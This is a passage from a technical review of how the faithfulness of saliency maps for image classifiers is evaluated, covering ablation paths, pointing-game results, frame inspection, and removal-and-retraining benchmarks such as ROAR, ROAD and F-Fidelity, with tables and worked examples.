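| Grad-CAM | 90.5% | 57.1% | 90.4% | 57.3% |

The optimised paths clearly beat the centre baseline, so they find objects, but they trail Grad-CAM by 6.2 points on VOC and 7.8 on COCO. With 1,000 images, each figure has a standard error of roughly 1 to 1.6 points, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Grad-CAM scored almost the same on the samples as on the full sets, which suggests the samples are representative and the optimised paths would also trail RISE and extremal perturbations.

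Extremal perturbations are the most informative comparison because they also come from optimised masks. They score higher, so optimising masks does not in itself lead to poor pointing. But Fong and colleagues prepared their maps for the pointing game by adding up only the masks that keep at most 20% of the image on VOC and 10% on COCO. They then blurred the sum with a filter whose standard deviation was 9% of the image's shorter side, or about 20 pixels for a 224 × 224 image. This pulls the peak towards the middle of the salient region, so some of the gap may be due to how each method turns its masks into a map.

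Sagemüller and Verdier compared the variants of their method on only 100 images, so the standard error is about 3 to 5 points, too large to separate variants with similar scores. Single retaining paths did badly, and boundary-straddling pairs did best on COCO, which fits the pairs' purpose of filtering out unstable features. In the comparison of fading and blurring, also on 100 images, the accuracies on VOC were 9 to 12 points below the 84.3% of the larger run.

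The results on ResNet50 also may not hold for newer networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* tested 13 saliency methods on eight networks, including vision transformers, and found that pointing accuracy depended heavily on the architecture. Some methods did worse than picking a point at random on some networks.

### Could the misses be faithful?

Sagemüller and Verdier suggest that some misses may occur because their method is sensitive to odd behaviour by the classifier. The watermark example shows that classifiers can behave this way. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also found that a deep network relied on the horses themselves in the same photographs, so we can't assume odd behaviour whenever a map misses.

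The misses could also have come from the search finding an adversarial mask that survived the smoothing, from the smoothing pushing the saliency towards the border, or from the search stopping at a poor path. The pointing score is the same in each case.

A removal test could show which of the misses are errors. For each photograph in which the optimised path misses and Grad-CAM hits, the experimenter would remove a small region around each map's peak, filling it with a replacement that the search did not use, and would also remove random regions of the same size as controls. If the suggestion is right, removing the path's region should lower the class score more than removing the random regions, and at least about as much as removing Grad-CAM's. If removing the path's region lowers the score no more than removing the random ones, the miss is an error. *Generating detailed saliency maps using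 model-agnostic methods* (2022) recommends combining the pointing game with a pixel-removal test because together they can reveal classifiers that work well but in a counterintuitive way.

Fong and Vedaldi had already done something similar on single photographs. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", their mask unexpectedly highlighted a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. When they blurred each object by hand, the score fell more for the spoon than for the jar. They then looked at some training images for this class, which seemed to contain more spoons than jars. On a photograph of a truck, another method had highlighted the rear bumper, which looked plausible, but blurring the bumper raised the score from 0.717 to 0.850, so it did not support the prediction.

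Sagemüller and Verdier did not run such a test, although it would have taken little compute. An accuracy of 84.3% on 1,000 photographs means roughly 157 misses if each photograph counts once. Testing two peaks and five random regions for each miss would take about 1,100 classifier evaluations, hardly more than the search for a single map. Without this test, their suggestion is a reasonable hypothesis, but the misses can't count as evidence that optimised paths are more faithful than Grad-CAM.

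## Looking at the frames: what inspection can and cannot show

The pointing game reduces a path to the position of one pixel, but every frame in the path is an image with its own class scores. Sagemüller and Verdier see this extra information as the main practical advantage of ablation paths, especially when a person can browse the frames interactively.

### Browsing a path

A person browses a path by viewing the frames in order, each next to its full list of class scores. The full list is useful because the target class's score alone doesn't show what the classifier detects instead. The table gives invented results for a photograph of a beagle on a lawn, with a blurred baseline image and masks that contain only 0s and 1s.

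| Area removed | Beagle | Highest other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93 | Foxhound, 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.90 | Foxhound, 0.06 |
| 40% | 0.62 | Foxhound, 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.21 | Jigsaw puzzle, 0.44 |
| 60% | 0.71 | Foxhound, 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.34 | Foxhound, 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.06 | Shower curtain, 0.12 |
| 100% | 0.01 | Shower curtain, 0.15 |

At 40%, the beagle score has fallen by a third, but the beagle and foxhound scores still add up to 0.93, down from 0.97 at the start. The classifier has lost the detail that separates the two similar breeds but still detects a dog. At 50%, the top class is unrelated to the photograph. This suggests that the classifier is responding to the edges of the gaps, as when ResNet-50 predicted crossword puzzles from blacked-out patches.

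At 60%, the classifier predicts "beagle" again. Removed pixels never return, so the change must come from removing something that was still visible at 50%. Either that part of the picture counted against the beagle, or the gaps at 50% happened to look like a puzzle. A second run with a different baseline image can help separate these explanations, because real counter-evidence should still lower the beagle score.

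The reader can next find the most reduced frame in which the class still ranks first, here the one at 80%. But with 1,000 classes, a class can rank first with a probability just above 0.001, so its score matters too. Someone who also required half the original score would choose the frame at 60%. The score declines gradually, from 0.71 to 0.34 to 0.06, so no single frame marks the point where the decisive feature disappeared. If the top class changes between two frames, computing a few more between them requires only one classifier evaluation each.

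Sometimes the class never ranks first, for example when someone asks about a class the classifier didn't predict. In that case, Sagemüller and Verdier take the frame with the highest score for the class. For critical applications, they suggest discarding a path that never crosses a decision boundary and using a different method.

### Comparing the two frames of a pair

Comparing a frame just inside the class's decision boundary with one just outside it is more direct, because the two should differ in only a few features.

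The constant-speed condition complicates the comparison because it makes both masks average t over the image. If the retaining frame shows an ear that the dissipating frame lacks, the dissipating frame must show an equal amount of something else, such as a strip of lawn. The class may have disappeared because the ear is missing or because the extra lawn lowers the class score.

A third frame can test this. Taking the smaller of the two mask values at every pixel produces an image with both the ear and the strip of lawn. If the classifier predicts "beagle" again, adding the ear was enough; otherwise, the lawn also mattered. This check follows from the definitions but is not in the paper.

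### What a single heat map loses

A heat map holds only one value per pixel, so condensing a path into a heat map discards all the class scores and most of each pixel's history. The three methods of condensing a path discard different information.

If the masks contain only 0s and 1s, averaging each pixel's visible share over time preserves the full order of removal, because the average equals the time when the pixel disappears. Averaging soft masks loses information, since a pixel that vanishes abruptly at t = 0.5 and one that stays half visible for nearly the whole path both get 0.5. The average also gives every moment the same weight, so according to Sagemüller and Verdier, the map can be distorted by differences between pixels that arise far from the decision boundary, where they hardly affect the classifier.

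Using the mask from the most ablated frame in which the classifier still detects the class avoids this distortion, but it captures only one point on the path. For the beagle, the map would mark the fifth of the image still visible at 80% ablation. It would not show any order within that fifth, or that the class had disappeared at 50% and returned.

For a pair of paths, the map is the average difference between the dissipating and the retaining mask along the paths. Sagemüller and Verdier found these maps comparatively good and stable. The map doesn't show what both paths treat alike, and it can't distinguish a large, brief difference from a smaller, longer one. A difference of 1 for a fifth of the path and a difference of 0.5 for two fifths both give 0.2. The values also average to zero over the image, so a colour scale that starts at zero hides the areas that the dissipating path kept longer.

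### Whether a path is faithful by construction

Sagemüller and Verdier argue that their method is faithful because every point on a path is an actual input to the network, and anyone can inspect the result. The credit that integrated gradients assigns to a pixel does not correspond to any such input.

If a frame shows only a patch of lawn and still gets a beagle score of 0.9, then the lawn and the blurred remainder are enough for that output, however odd this looks. When a saliency map highlights something unexpected, a person looking at it can't tell whether the model or the map is at fault. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, illustrates this problem with a photograph of a bird. The frame's score helps because it shows that the classifier does respond this way to the frame, but it doesn't show whether the lawn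 contributed to the decision on the intact photograph.

A frame can explain that decision only if the classifier recognises the frame for the same reasons as the photograph. Sagemüller and Verdier concede that nobody can verify this for a black-box model and that it is "simply not true in general".

A classifier's score can stay nearly the same while the reasons for it change. Suppose a model's beagle score is the larger of two internal signals, one for faces and one for fur. On the intact photograph, the face signal is 0.93 and the fur signal is 0.30. A mask then hides the face, and its soft edges happen to raise the fur signal to 0.90. The score falls only from 0.93 to 0.90, so the face seems hardly to matter, although it alone produced the original score. A photograph of two dogs could give the same two scores without any artefact, because the second dog would still be visible after the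 first one's face was hidden, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the scores alone.

A classifier could detect artificially altered images and treat them differently. This risk applies to every method that tests a model only through its inputs and outputs.

### The same output from different internal features

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* measured how far this can go. Its optimiser, which closely resembles the search for ablation paths, looks for nested masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image and averages them into a saliency map. It does not smooth the masks.

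The researchers compared the network's activations, the strengths with which its internal units respond, for the original and altered photographs. They used the squared deviation, which is 0 if no activation has changed, and the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the units respond in the same proportions and 0 if no unit responds to both images. They also ran the optimiser with a constraint that blocks updates pushing an activation away from its original value. The table gives results for the network VGG16, with insertion areas on ImageNet photographs and activations from the last layer that extracts features.

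| Method | Insertion area | Squared deviation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, no constraint | 0.729 | 3.619 | 0.344 |
| Optimised, activations constrained | 0.512 | 0.545 | 0.688 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.473 | 0.671 | 0.583 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.755 | 0.537 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 1.173 | 0.260 |

Without the constraint, the squared deviation is 6.6 times as large, and on ResNet50 it is 3.6 times as large. A looser constraint, which only blocks updates that activate units inactive for the original photograph, gave an insertion area of 0.566. Much of the unconstrained optimiser's advantage therefore probably came from features that played no part in the original decision.

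Changed activations are not suspicious in themselves, because removing half the picture should deactivate the units that responded to that half. They are worrying when the network still recognises the class but its internal state is very different. Integrated gradients has an even lower cosine similarity than the unconstrained optimiser, but its insertion area shows that the network usually stopped recognising the class as well. The researchers call activations a proxy, since similar activations don't prove that the network used them in the same way.

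Extremal perturbations also use smooth optimised masks, and their deviation is close to that of the constrained optimiser, which is encouraging for smoothed ablation paths. Sagemüller and Verdier did not measure activations, so it is unknown how their own frames compare. Anyone with access to the classifier's internal layers can measure the deviation for each frame, using random masks of the same area as a control.

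### Sorting the responses along a path

Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, tries to get more information from the outputs alone. The method, published in August 2026, takes two images that differ in one factor, for example the same beagle on grass and on sand. It starts from a shared uninformative image and reveals both images in step, like two ablation paths run backwards. At each step, it records the difference between the two class scores. The difference between the fully revealed images then determines how to interpret the earlier ones:

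- If the final difference is substantial, earlier differences with the same sign count as evidence.
- Earlier differences with the opposite sign count as contradiction.
- If the final difference is negligible, all the differences along the way count as fragility.

Suppose the differences at four steps are 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The evidence is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.2 and the contradiction is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. If the last value were 0.01 instead, the background would have almost no effect on the complete photograph, and the whole response, about 0.15, would be fragility. Someone who looked only at partly revealed images would think the background mattered.

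Lei You tested this on ImageNet-9, which shows the same foreground objects on different backgrounds. The main comparison used 32 of the 72 classifiers and 8,289 matched pairs of cases. In each pair, the total response was nearly the same but the classifier behaved differently in separate tests. Those tests checked, for example, whether a new background changed the prediction, or whether noise and blur could change it when the new background had not. The largest of the three components corresponded to an observed behaviour in 96.4% of cases, compared with 35.0% for the total response.

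The 35.0% is very easy to beat, because a single total gives no basis for choosing among the three components. Part of the agreement also follows from the setup, because the separate test for fragile behaviour considers only cases with a final difference below 0.02, the same threshold that the method uses to assign fragility. In a harder comparison, Lei You trained a predictor of the behaviours on some families of networks and tested it on others. The predictor scored 0.862, where 0.5 is chance, when it used the three components and the final difference, and 0.867 when it used a handful of simpler statistics about the same responses.

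Lei You revealed the same pairs of images both by fading in the whole picture and by adding it patch by patch. The total response was about 1.8 times as large with patches as with fading. Contradiction grew by about the same factor, fragility grew more than fourfold, and evidence hardly changed. Most of the additional response therefore came from how the picture was revealed. Hard-edged masks avoid ghostly overlays, but in this experiment they produced more responses that had no counterpart in the complete images.

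The three components describe how outputs behave along a path but, as Lei You stresses, they don't identify the cause. Fragility can result from strange inputs, an uncertain prediction or poor calibration. The method can indicate that a frame is a poor guide to the original decision, but it can't confirm that the reasons are the same.

### How people misread frames

To a person, a grey patch looks like missing content, but the classifier may respond to the patch and its edges. A person can also overlook traces of the target image that the classifier still receives. At a mask value of 0.95, a colour difference of 100 levels between the target and baseline images, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, shrinks to 5 levels. The area looks empty on a screen, but an adversarial mask can exploit many such traces at once. It helps to round the masks to 0 or 1 and classify the frames again, or to subtract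 the baseline image from the frame and increase the contrast of what remains.

Someone who starts with the intact photograph knows what to look for, and may recognise a beagle in a few brown smudges. It is better to show the most reduced frame first to a person who hasn't seen the photograph.

Experiments on saliency maps suggest that people are also too ready to believe what an explanation seems to show. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each. Many used photographs of birds with the species names hidden, so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. With Grad-CAM maps, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

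In another task, participants saw four possible predictions, each with its own map, and tried to choose the correct one. They succeeded in 71.2% of cases when the classifier was right, but in only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues also asked which of the four classes the classifier had predicted. Participants identified it in 69.2% of cases when the classifier was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. Viewers of a frame don't have to guess the prediction if the class scores are listed next to the image.

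*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people in HIVE studies rate vague concepts on a fine scale, and that such ratings tend to be unreliable. The objection concerns methods that compare an image with stored examples. It applies less to choosing between four maps, which requires no rating. A more important limit is that participants mostly judge whether a prediction is correct, and even a perfectly faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may not reveal the error.

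*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used a task closer to the purpose of a saliency map. Its 1,150 participants had to learn to predict a classifier's output, whether or not that output was correct. In each of three rounds, they studied five images with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output for seven new images without any explanation. While studying, some participants saw saliency maps, others saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of generally eye-catching areas, unrelated to the classifier.

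How much the maps helped depended on the problem. One classifier separated huskies from wolves partly by the background. After three rounds, participants who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted its output correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% without maps and 61.4% with the control maps. For two families of leaves, three of the six methods helped significantly. Participants using those methods reached final accuracies of 82.4% to 86.3%, compared with 78.6% without maps. For kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused, no method helped significantly.

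Methods with better deletion scores were not more useful to people, and the relation may even have been slightly negative. Only six methods were compared per problem, but the result means that a good deletion score does not guarantee that people will understand the classifier better. Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed for the foxes because they show which parts of an image influence the classifier, but not which features of those parts matter. A highlighted ear could matter for its shape, colour or fur.

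Ablation frames have much the same limit, because a mask also selects places. A suitable baseline image can narrow the question, however. With a greyscale copy of the photograph as the baseline, the path removes only colour, and a fox score that stays high to the end shows that the classifier can do without it. (Such a path deliberately breaks the assumption that the baseline image gets a low score.)

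Neither group of researchers tested frames, so it is still unknown whether people learn more from browsing a path than from a single map. If someone finds the frames convincing, that shows only that the frames are plausible, as with the 22 people who chose between maps in the inpainting study. Colin and colleagues' design could settle the question cheaply, since they put the cost of testing one method at about $50 per problem.

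## Distortions from the shape of the removed area and from retraining

A frame shows the outline of the removed area as well as what remains of the image. Suppose a saliency map marks exactly the pixels of a bird, and an experimenter paints them grey. The picture now contains a grey patch shaped like a bird. A person would recognise the silhouette, and a classifier might too. If the class score stays high for this reason, the map gets a bad deletion area even though it marked the right pixels.

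Changing the grey to another constant colour doesn't help, because the clue is where pixels are missing. Training a network on such images makes this clue stronger, because the network can then learn any link between holes and classes, even if the holes look nothing like the objects.

### How much a mask can reveal

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separated the information in the remaining pixels from the information in the mask. Let C be the class, M the mask with a 1 for every removed pixel, and x′ the image after removal and filling. The mutual information I(a; b) measures, in bits, how much a reveals about b, and a vertical bar means "when this is already known". Then

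I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is the information the altered image gives about the class, which limits how accurate a network trained on such images can be. The test is meant to measure only one term on the right, I(x′; C | M), which is the information about the class in the remaining pixels. I(M; C) is the information about the class in the mask, and the last term is the part of that information that the altered image does not reveal.

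Rong and colleagues give the example of two classes that differ only in whether an object is on the left or the right. Suppose both are equally common, the background is uniform, and the map marks the object exactly. The remaining pixels carry no information about the class, so the first term on the right is 0. The mask's position gives the side, which is 1 bit. If the fill is a colour that occurs nowhere else, the mask can be read off the image, so the subtracted term is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A network trained on these images can classify them all correctly. If the fill matches the background perfectly, the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, as it should be when the map marks all the informative pixels.

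To see how large the effect is on real photographs, they trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for the full images. Another small network identified almost perfectly which pixels had the constant fill colour. Because both networks were trained to detect or use masks, these results show how much information is available, but not that an ordinary classifier uses it.

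### Filling holes from their neighbours

As a remedy, Rong and colleagues proposed noisy linear imputation, which makes the holes harder to detect. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, where the four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If some neighbours are also missing, a computer finds all the missing values together by solving a system of equations. Adding a little random noise then keeps a network from recognising the exact averages.

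One study ranked eight saliency methods on CIFAR-10 in several ways and measured how well the rankings agreed using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most salient first and least salient first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most salient first and least salient first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
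| With and without retraining, most salient first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least salient first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The outline of the removed area can explain much of the disagreement in the first column. If the outline helps a retrained network classify images, accuracy rises in both orders of removal. Higher accuracy counts against a saliency map when the most salient pixels are removed first, but in its favour when the least salient are removed first. With retraining and removed pixels filled with a constant colour, smoothed integrated gradients ranked last of four related methods in one order and first in the other. With noisy linear imputation, it ranked first in both.

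Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it now made little difference to the ranking, and they called the resulting method remove and debias (ROAD). This cut the time needed to evaluate one saliency method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. Tests on larger photographs of food supported the findings.

However, two tests can agree and both be wrong. The best pixels to keep often aren't the best to remove, and Rong and colleagues say that perfect agreement may not be desirable. The fill is also least convincing for large holes with clear outlines, because averaging leaves a smooth patch in the middle. A bird-shaped hole in a textured meadow would probably still be visible.

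### Retraining after the removal

ROAD was a reaction to remove and retrain (ROAR), an older and much more compute-intensive scheme that Hooker and colleagues introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The experimenter makes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces a set share of the most salient pixels in each, and trains a new network on the altered training images. The lower the network's accuracy on the altered test images, the better the saliency method. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of method and share of removed pixels.

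Retraining addresses the problem of off-distribution inputs. The new network has been trained on thousands of damaged images, so low accuracy can't be due to unfamiliarity with them. A check on artificial data used a ranking in which the informative inputs were removed last. Under ROAR, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to disappear.

High accuracy is harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues note that if several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. The map may have ranked the wrong pixels first, or it may have ranked the right ones first while other pixels with the same information remained.

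The main objection to retraining is that it tests a new network instead of the one that needs explaining. In the example of the husky classifier that relies on snow, a faithful map leads the experimenter to remove the snow from every photograph. The new network learns to recognise the dogs instead, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a bad result. According to *GANMEX* (2020), which compares ROAR with removal tests on a fixed network, ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. This is reasonable to want to know, but it is different from whether the map is faithful to the original network.

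### Why well-founded maps did badly

ROAR became known for the surprising result that many popular saliency methods did no better than a random ranking. At the AAAI conference in 2026, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, traced this result to the unrealistic assumption that the top-ranked pixels include everything useful for the task. A classifier may never have learned to use some of that information, and a faithful map need not mark evidence that the classifier ignores.

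They also identify a "sign issue". Many saliency maps give negative values to pixels that count against the class. These pixels often lie on the object, but removing pixels from the highest value down leaves them until last, so a retrained network can still learn from them.

Negative values on the object can be correct. Because a classifier's probabilities sum to 1, a feature can raise the raw output of its own class and still lower that class's probability. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, with raw outputs of 2 for "beagle" and 0 for "foxhound", so the beagle's probability is 0.88. If an ear then adds 0.5 to "beagle" and 1.5 to "foxhound", the beagle's probability falls to 0.73. The ear correctly gets a negative value for the beagle's probability, even though it is strong evidence that the photograph shows a dog.

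In one experiment, Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels from small images in three collections. Under ROAR, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random. Ranking pixels by absolute value addresses the sign issue. They prefer to keep the most salient pixels instead of removing them, so that higher accuracy is better. Integrated gradients then came first on all three collections.

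To save time and stay closer to the original classifier, they also fine-tune it, continuing its training briefly instead of training a new one. The most restricted version adjusts only the last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, it is about 100 times as fast as full retraining.

Part of the evidence for these schemes is circular. Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to do best on theoretical grounds, and they treat its success as a sign that the test works. The test also favoured integrated gradients by using the same baseline image. Keeping the salient pixels still leaves information in their outline, which now helps the map's score, so a bird-shaped patch of pixels could produce high accuracy because of its shape. Freezing most of the network probably limits this, because the frozen layers can't learn new shapes.

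Their large-scale results are more informative because they partly contradicted the theory. On ImageNet, the gap in accuracy between keeping and removing the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients was 21.50 on ResNet50 but only 3.31 on the transformer SwinT, where the method's curves were almost the same as those of a random ranking.

### How blurring a map can improve its score

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) gave an early hint that these benchmarks reward smooth maps. Its detailed maps did slightly worse under ROAR than Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, but smoothing them removed the difference.

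Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, explain why such a gain should arouse suspicion. Blurring a map uses only the map, not the classifier. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, says that processing of this kind can't add information about anything else. If A is the map, Ã the blurred map, X the image, and Z stands for the classifier and the saliency method, then

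I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X).

The ROAR result can nevertheless improve, as Song and colleagues prove with an image of two pixels. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the class is the value of pixel 1. The map marks pixel 1 or pixel 2 with equal probability, depending on Z, and ROAR sets the marked pixel to 0. When the map marks pixel 2, the class remains visible. The best possible retrained accuracy is 75%. A map that always marks pixel 1 contains no information about Z, but it lowers the accuracy to 50%, which is chance and therefore a perfect ROAR result.

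They then tested two simple operations on real maps, a slight Gaussian blur and max-pooling, which gives each pixel the highest value in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three shares of removed pixels gave 81 comparisons for each operation. The table shows how often the processed map did better than the original.

| Benchmark | Max-pooling | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
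| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

Many of the individual differences were small, and Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, showed no clear pattern.

These counts alone don't prove that the benchmarks are wrong. The theorem limits how much information a map contains, but blurring a noisy map may still improve its ranking of the pixels, just as averaging several noisy measurements can bring the result closer to the truth without adding information.

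A comparison without any real saliency maps is harder to dismiss, because the choice of what to remove doesn't depend on a classifier. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area. The table shows the accuracy after retraining.

| Area removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
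| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

At 50%, the rectangle does better than the scattered pixels by more than 40 percentage points. This is probably because neighbouring pixels are so alike that a network can infer single missing pixels from those around them, but it can't infer the middle of a large hole. Consistent with this, a map's roughness, measured by the differences between neighbouring values, accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods under ROAR.

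Song and colleagues recommend reporting this roughness alongside the scores. A stricter control would be a random map with the same roughness as the real one, since a random ranking of single pixels is too easy to beat. Some recent work also avoids relying on a single test. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses removal tests with and without retraining, a test designed to counter leakage, and a localization test.

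### Making the classifier familiar with masks

Training a classifier on randomly masked inputs is a middle course between leaving it unprepared and retraining it for every map. Because the masks are unrelated to the class, the classifier can get used to gaps without learning to associate their outlines with particular classes.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) study off-distribution inputs to text models in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Against the usual complaint about such inputs, they argue that if removing a word changes a trained model's output, the removal caused the change, however strange the input. A model trained on such inputs would be a different model. In their view, the problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but the model's response to unfamiliar inputs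 depends partly on chance.

For example, suppose a model learns to rate single words as positive or negative. Removing the word leaves only a placeholder that never occurred in training. The word's importance is its score minus the placeholder's, and the placeholder's score depends largely on the model's random initial weights.

Hase and colleagues therefore add a second copy of every training text, keeping a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. Compared with ordinary models, the resulting models were on average 0.7 percentage points less accurate on intact texts, but up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with words removed at random. The choice of replacement for the removed words also hardly mattered. Explanations often scored worse on these models, in one case by 24 points on comprehensiveness. Hase and colleagues interpret this as a sign that explanations had an unfair advantage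 on ordinary models, because unfamiliar inputs can more easily push a model's confidence to 0 or 1.

Masked training works best when it is done before the model is put to use, so that the model tested is also the model in use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this with the language model RoBERTa and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets. Hase and colleagues criticise an alternative, EVAL-X, because it uses a separate model for evaluation, which may not reflect the model that made the decisions.

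*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on images with random gaps and evaluates all the maps on that copy instead of the original classifier. No test removes more of an image than was removed in training. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, the limit is 10%, and the map marks 400 pixels. Half of the marked pixels would be 200, which is over the limit, so the test removes 100 of those 200, chosen at random. The random choice also breaks up the outline of the marked region.

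They checked the method on maps whose correct order they knew, by adding increasing amounts of noise to a map and testing whether removing the marked pixels ranked the cleaner versions higher. The table gives rank correlations for ResNet classifiers, with the published signs reversed so that 1 is the correct order and −1 is the exact opposite. "Partial removal" also removes a random part of the marked pixels, but uses the original classifier.

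| Images and map | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In three of the four rows, partial removal alone produces the correct order, so fine-tuning makes a visible difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. Noise also makes a map rougher, so even a test that only scored smoother maps higher would pass this check.

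ROAR almost exactly reverses the order for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, which seems to contradict its tendency to rank blurred maps higher. One possible explanation is that a coherent hole removes more information than scattered gaps do, but its outline is also easier to detect. Which of these opposing effects is stronger may depend on the images. This can't fully explain the reversal, because plain removal also gets the order wrong without retraining.

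All of these schemes assume that training on masked images doesn't change which features the classifier relies on. For example, a network that used to recognise dogs by their heads may learn to use their legs as well, because the head is often missing from the masked images. The map for the original network would then do worse on the retrained copy, even if it described the original accurately. A simple first check would be to compare the two networks' maps for the same photographs.

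### What carries over to ablation paths

None of these studies tested ablation paths, so the following table is an inference from how the paths work.

| Problem | Path for one image | Ranking of methods on a dataset | Effect of smooth masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outline reveals the class | Possible if the hole looks like the object | Yes, especially with retraining | Softer outline, but its position and size remain |
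| Retraining replaces the model | No, the classifier stays fixed | Yes, under ROAR and similar schemes | A new network can learn to read faint traces |
| Unused or negative evidence remains | No, the fixed classifier can't learn to use it | Yes, with retraining | Little change |
| Coherent holes have an advantage | Possible, but it may be reversed | Yes | Favours smooth optimised paths over speckled maps |
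| Masked training changes the model | Yes, if the path uses the retrained model | Yes | Training needs smooth masks too |

On a single path, speckled holes may have the advantage over coherent ones, because a fixed classifier can't learn to ignore speckled damage as a retrained network does. Many small gaps may disrupt the fixed classifier so much that the class score falls early, as in the photograph of the mountain dog, which a person could still recognise. Someone comparing a smoothed optimised path with a speckled map should therefore also score the speckled map after applying the same smoothing.

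Smooth masks have an apparent advantage in an argument by Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*. They criticise ROAR and ROAD for removing pixels all or nothing, because every pixel not yet removed keeps all its information, and they call for gradual removal. But fading a pixel doesn't erase it for a network that can adapt. Solving the blending formula for the target image gives

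x0 = (x(t) − m · x1) / (1 − m).

At a mask value of 0.95, a network that has learned the mask and the baseline image x1 can recover the original pixel, apart from rounding errors, by subtracting 0.95 · x1 and multiplying the result by 20. A fixed classifier hasn't learned to do this, but a retrained one could, so anyone who combines ablation paths with retraining should round the masks to 0 or 1 first.

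The remedies don't transfer easily to ablation paths either. Like inpainting, noisy linear imputation has to compute a new fill for every mask. F-Fidelity limits how much of the image is removed, but the boundary conditions require a path to remove all of it, so a limit of 10% would cover only the first tenth of the path. Training on random masks of every size would cover the rest, but all a classifier can learn from a nearly empty image is how common each class is.

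## A full check from start to finish

To compare how faithful two saliency maps are, you have to choose a class, an output, a replacement for the removed pixels and several other settings. Each choice can change the result, so it's best to make them all before seeing any scores. The procedure proposed below is based on the definitions of ablation paths and on published experiments with similar removal tests, but no study has tested it as a whole.

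1. State the claim under test, because a removal test can support only claims about the effect of replacing pixels.
2. Fix the class and the output. The probability of the class predicted for the intact image is a good default, because the map is supposed to explain that prediction.
3. Fix two unlike baseline images and the step size, because the best ranking depends on the replacement and a researcher could otherwise keep whichever setting gave the preferred result.
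4. Score the maps and the control maps on the same images, because a score means little without knowing what an uninformative map would get.
5. Inspect frames chosen by a rule, because a person who picks frames freely can find some to support almost any story.
6. Report all the scores, including those that count against the preferred map.

### The claim and the settings

Saliency methods measure different things. The plain gradient describes how the output responds to small changes, while a removal test replaces pixels completely. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on linear models of credit records and skin photographs. In a linear model, the gradient describes the effect of small changes exactly, but it scored only slightly higher than random values on a removal test. A low removal score therefore doesn't refute a claim about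 small changes. For such claims, the paper proposes a separate measure that accounts for the direction in which each input changed, though this measure worked less well on images.

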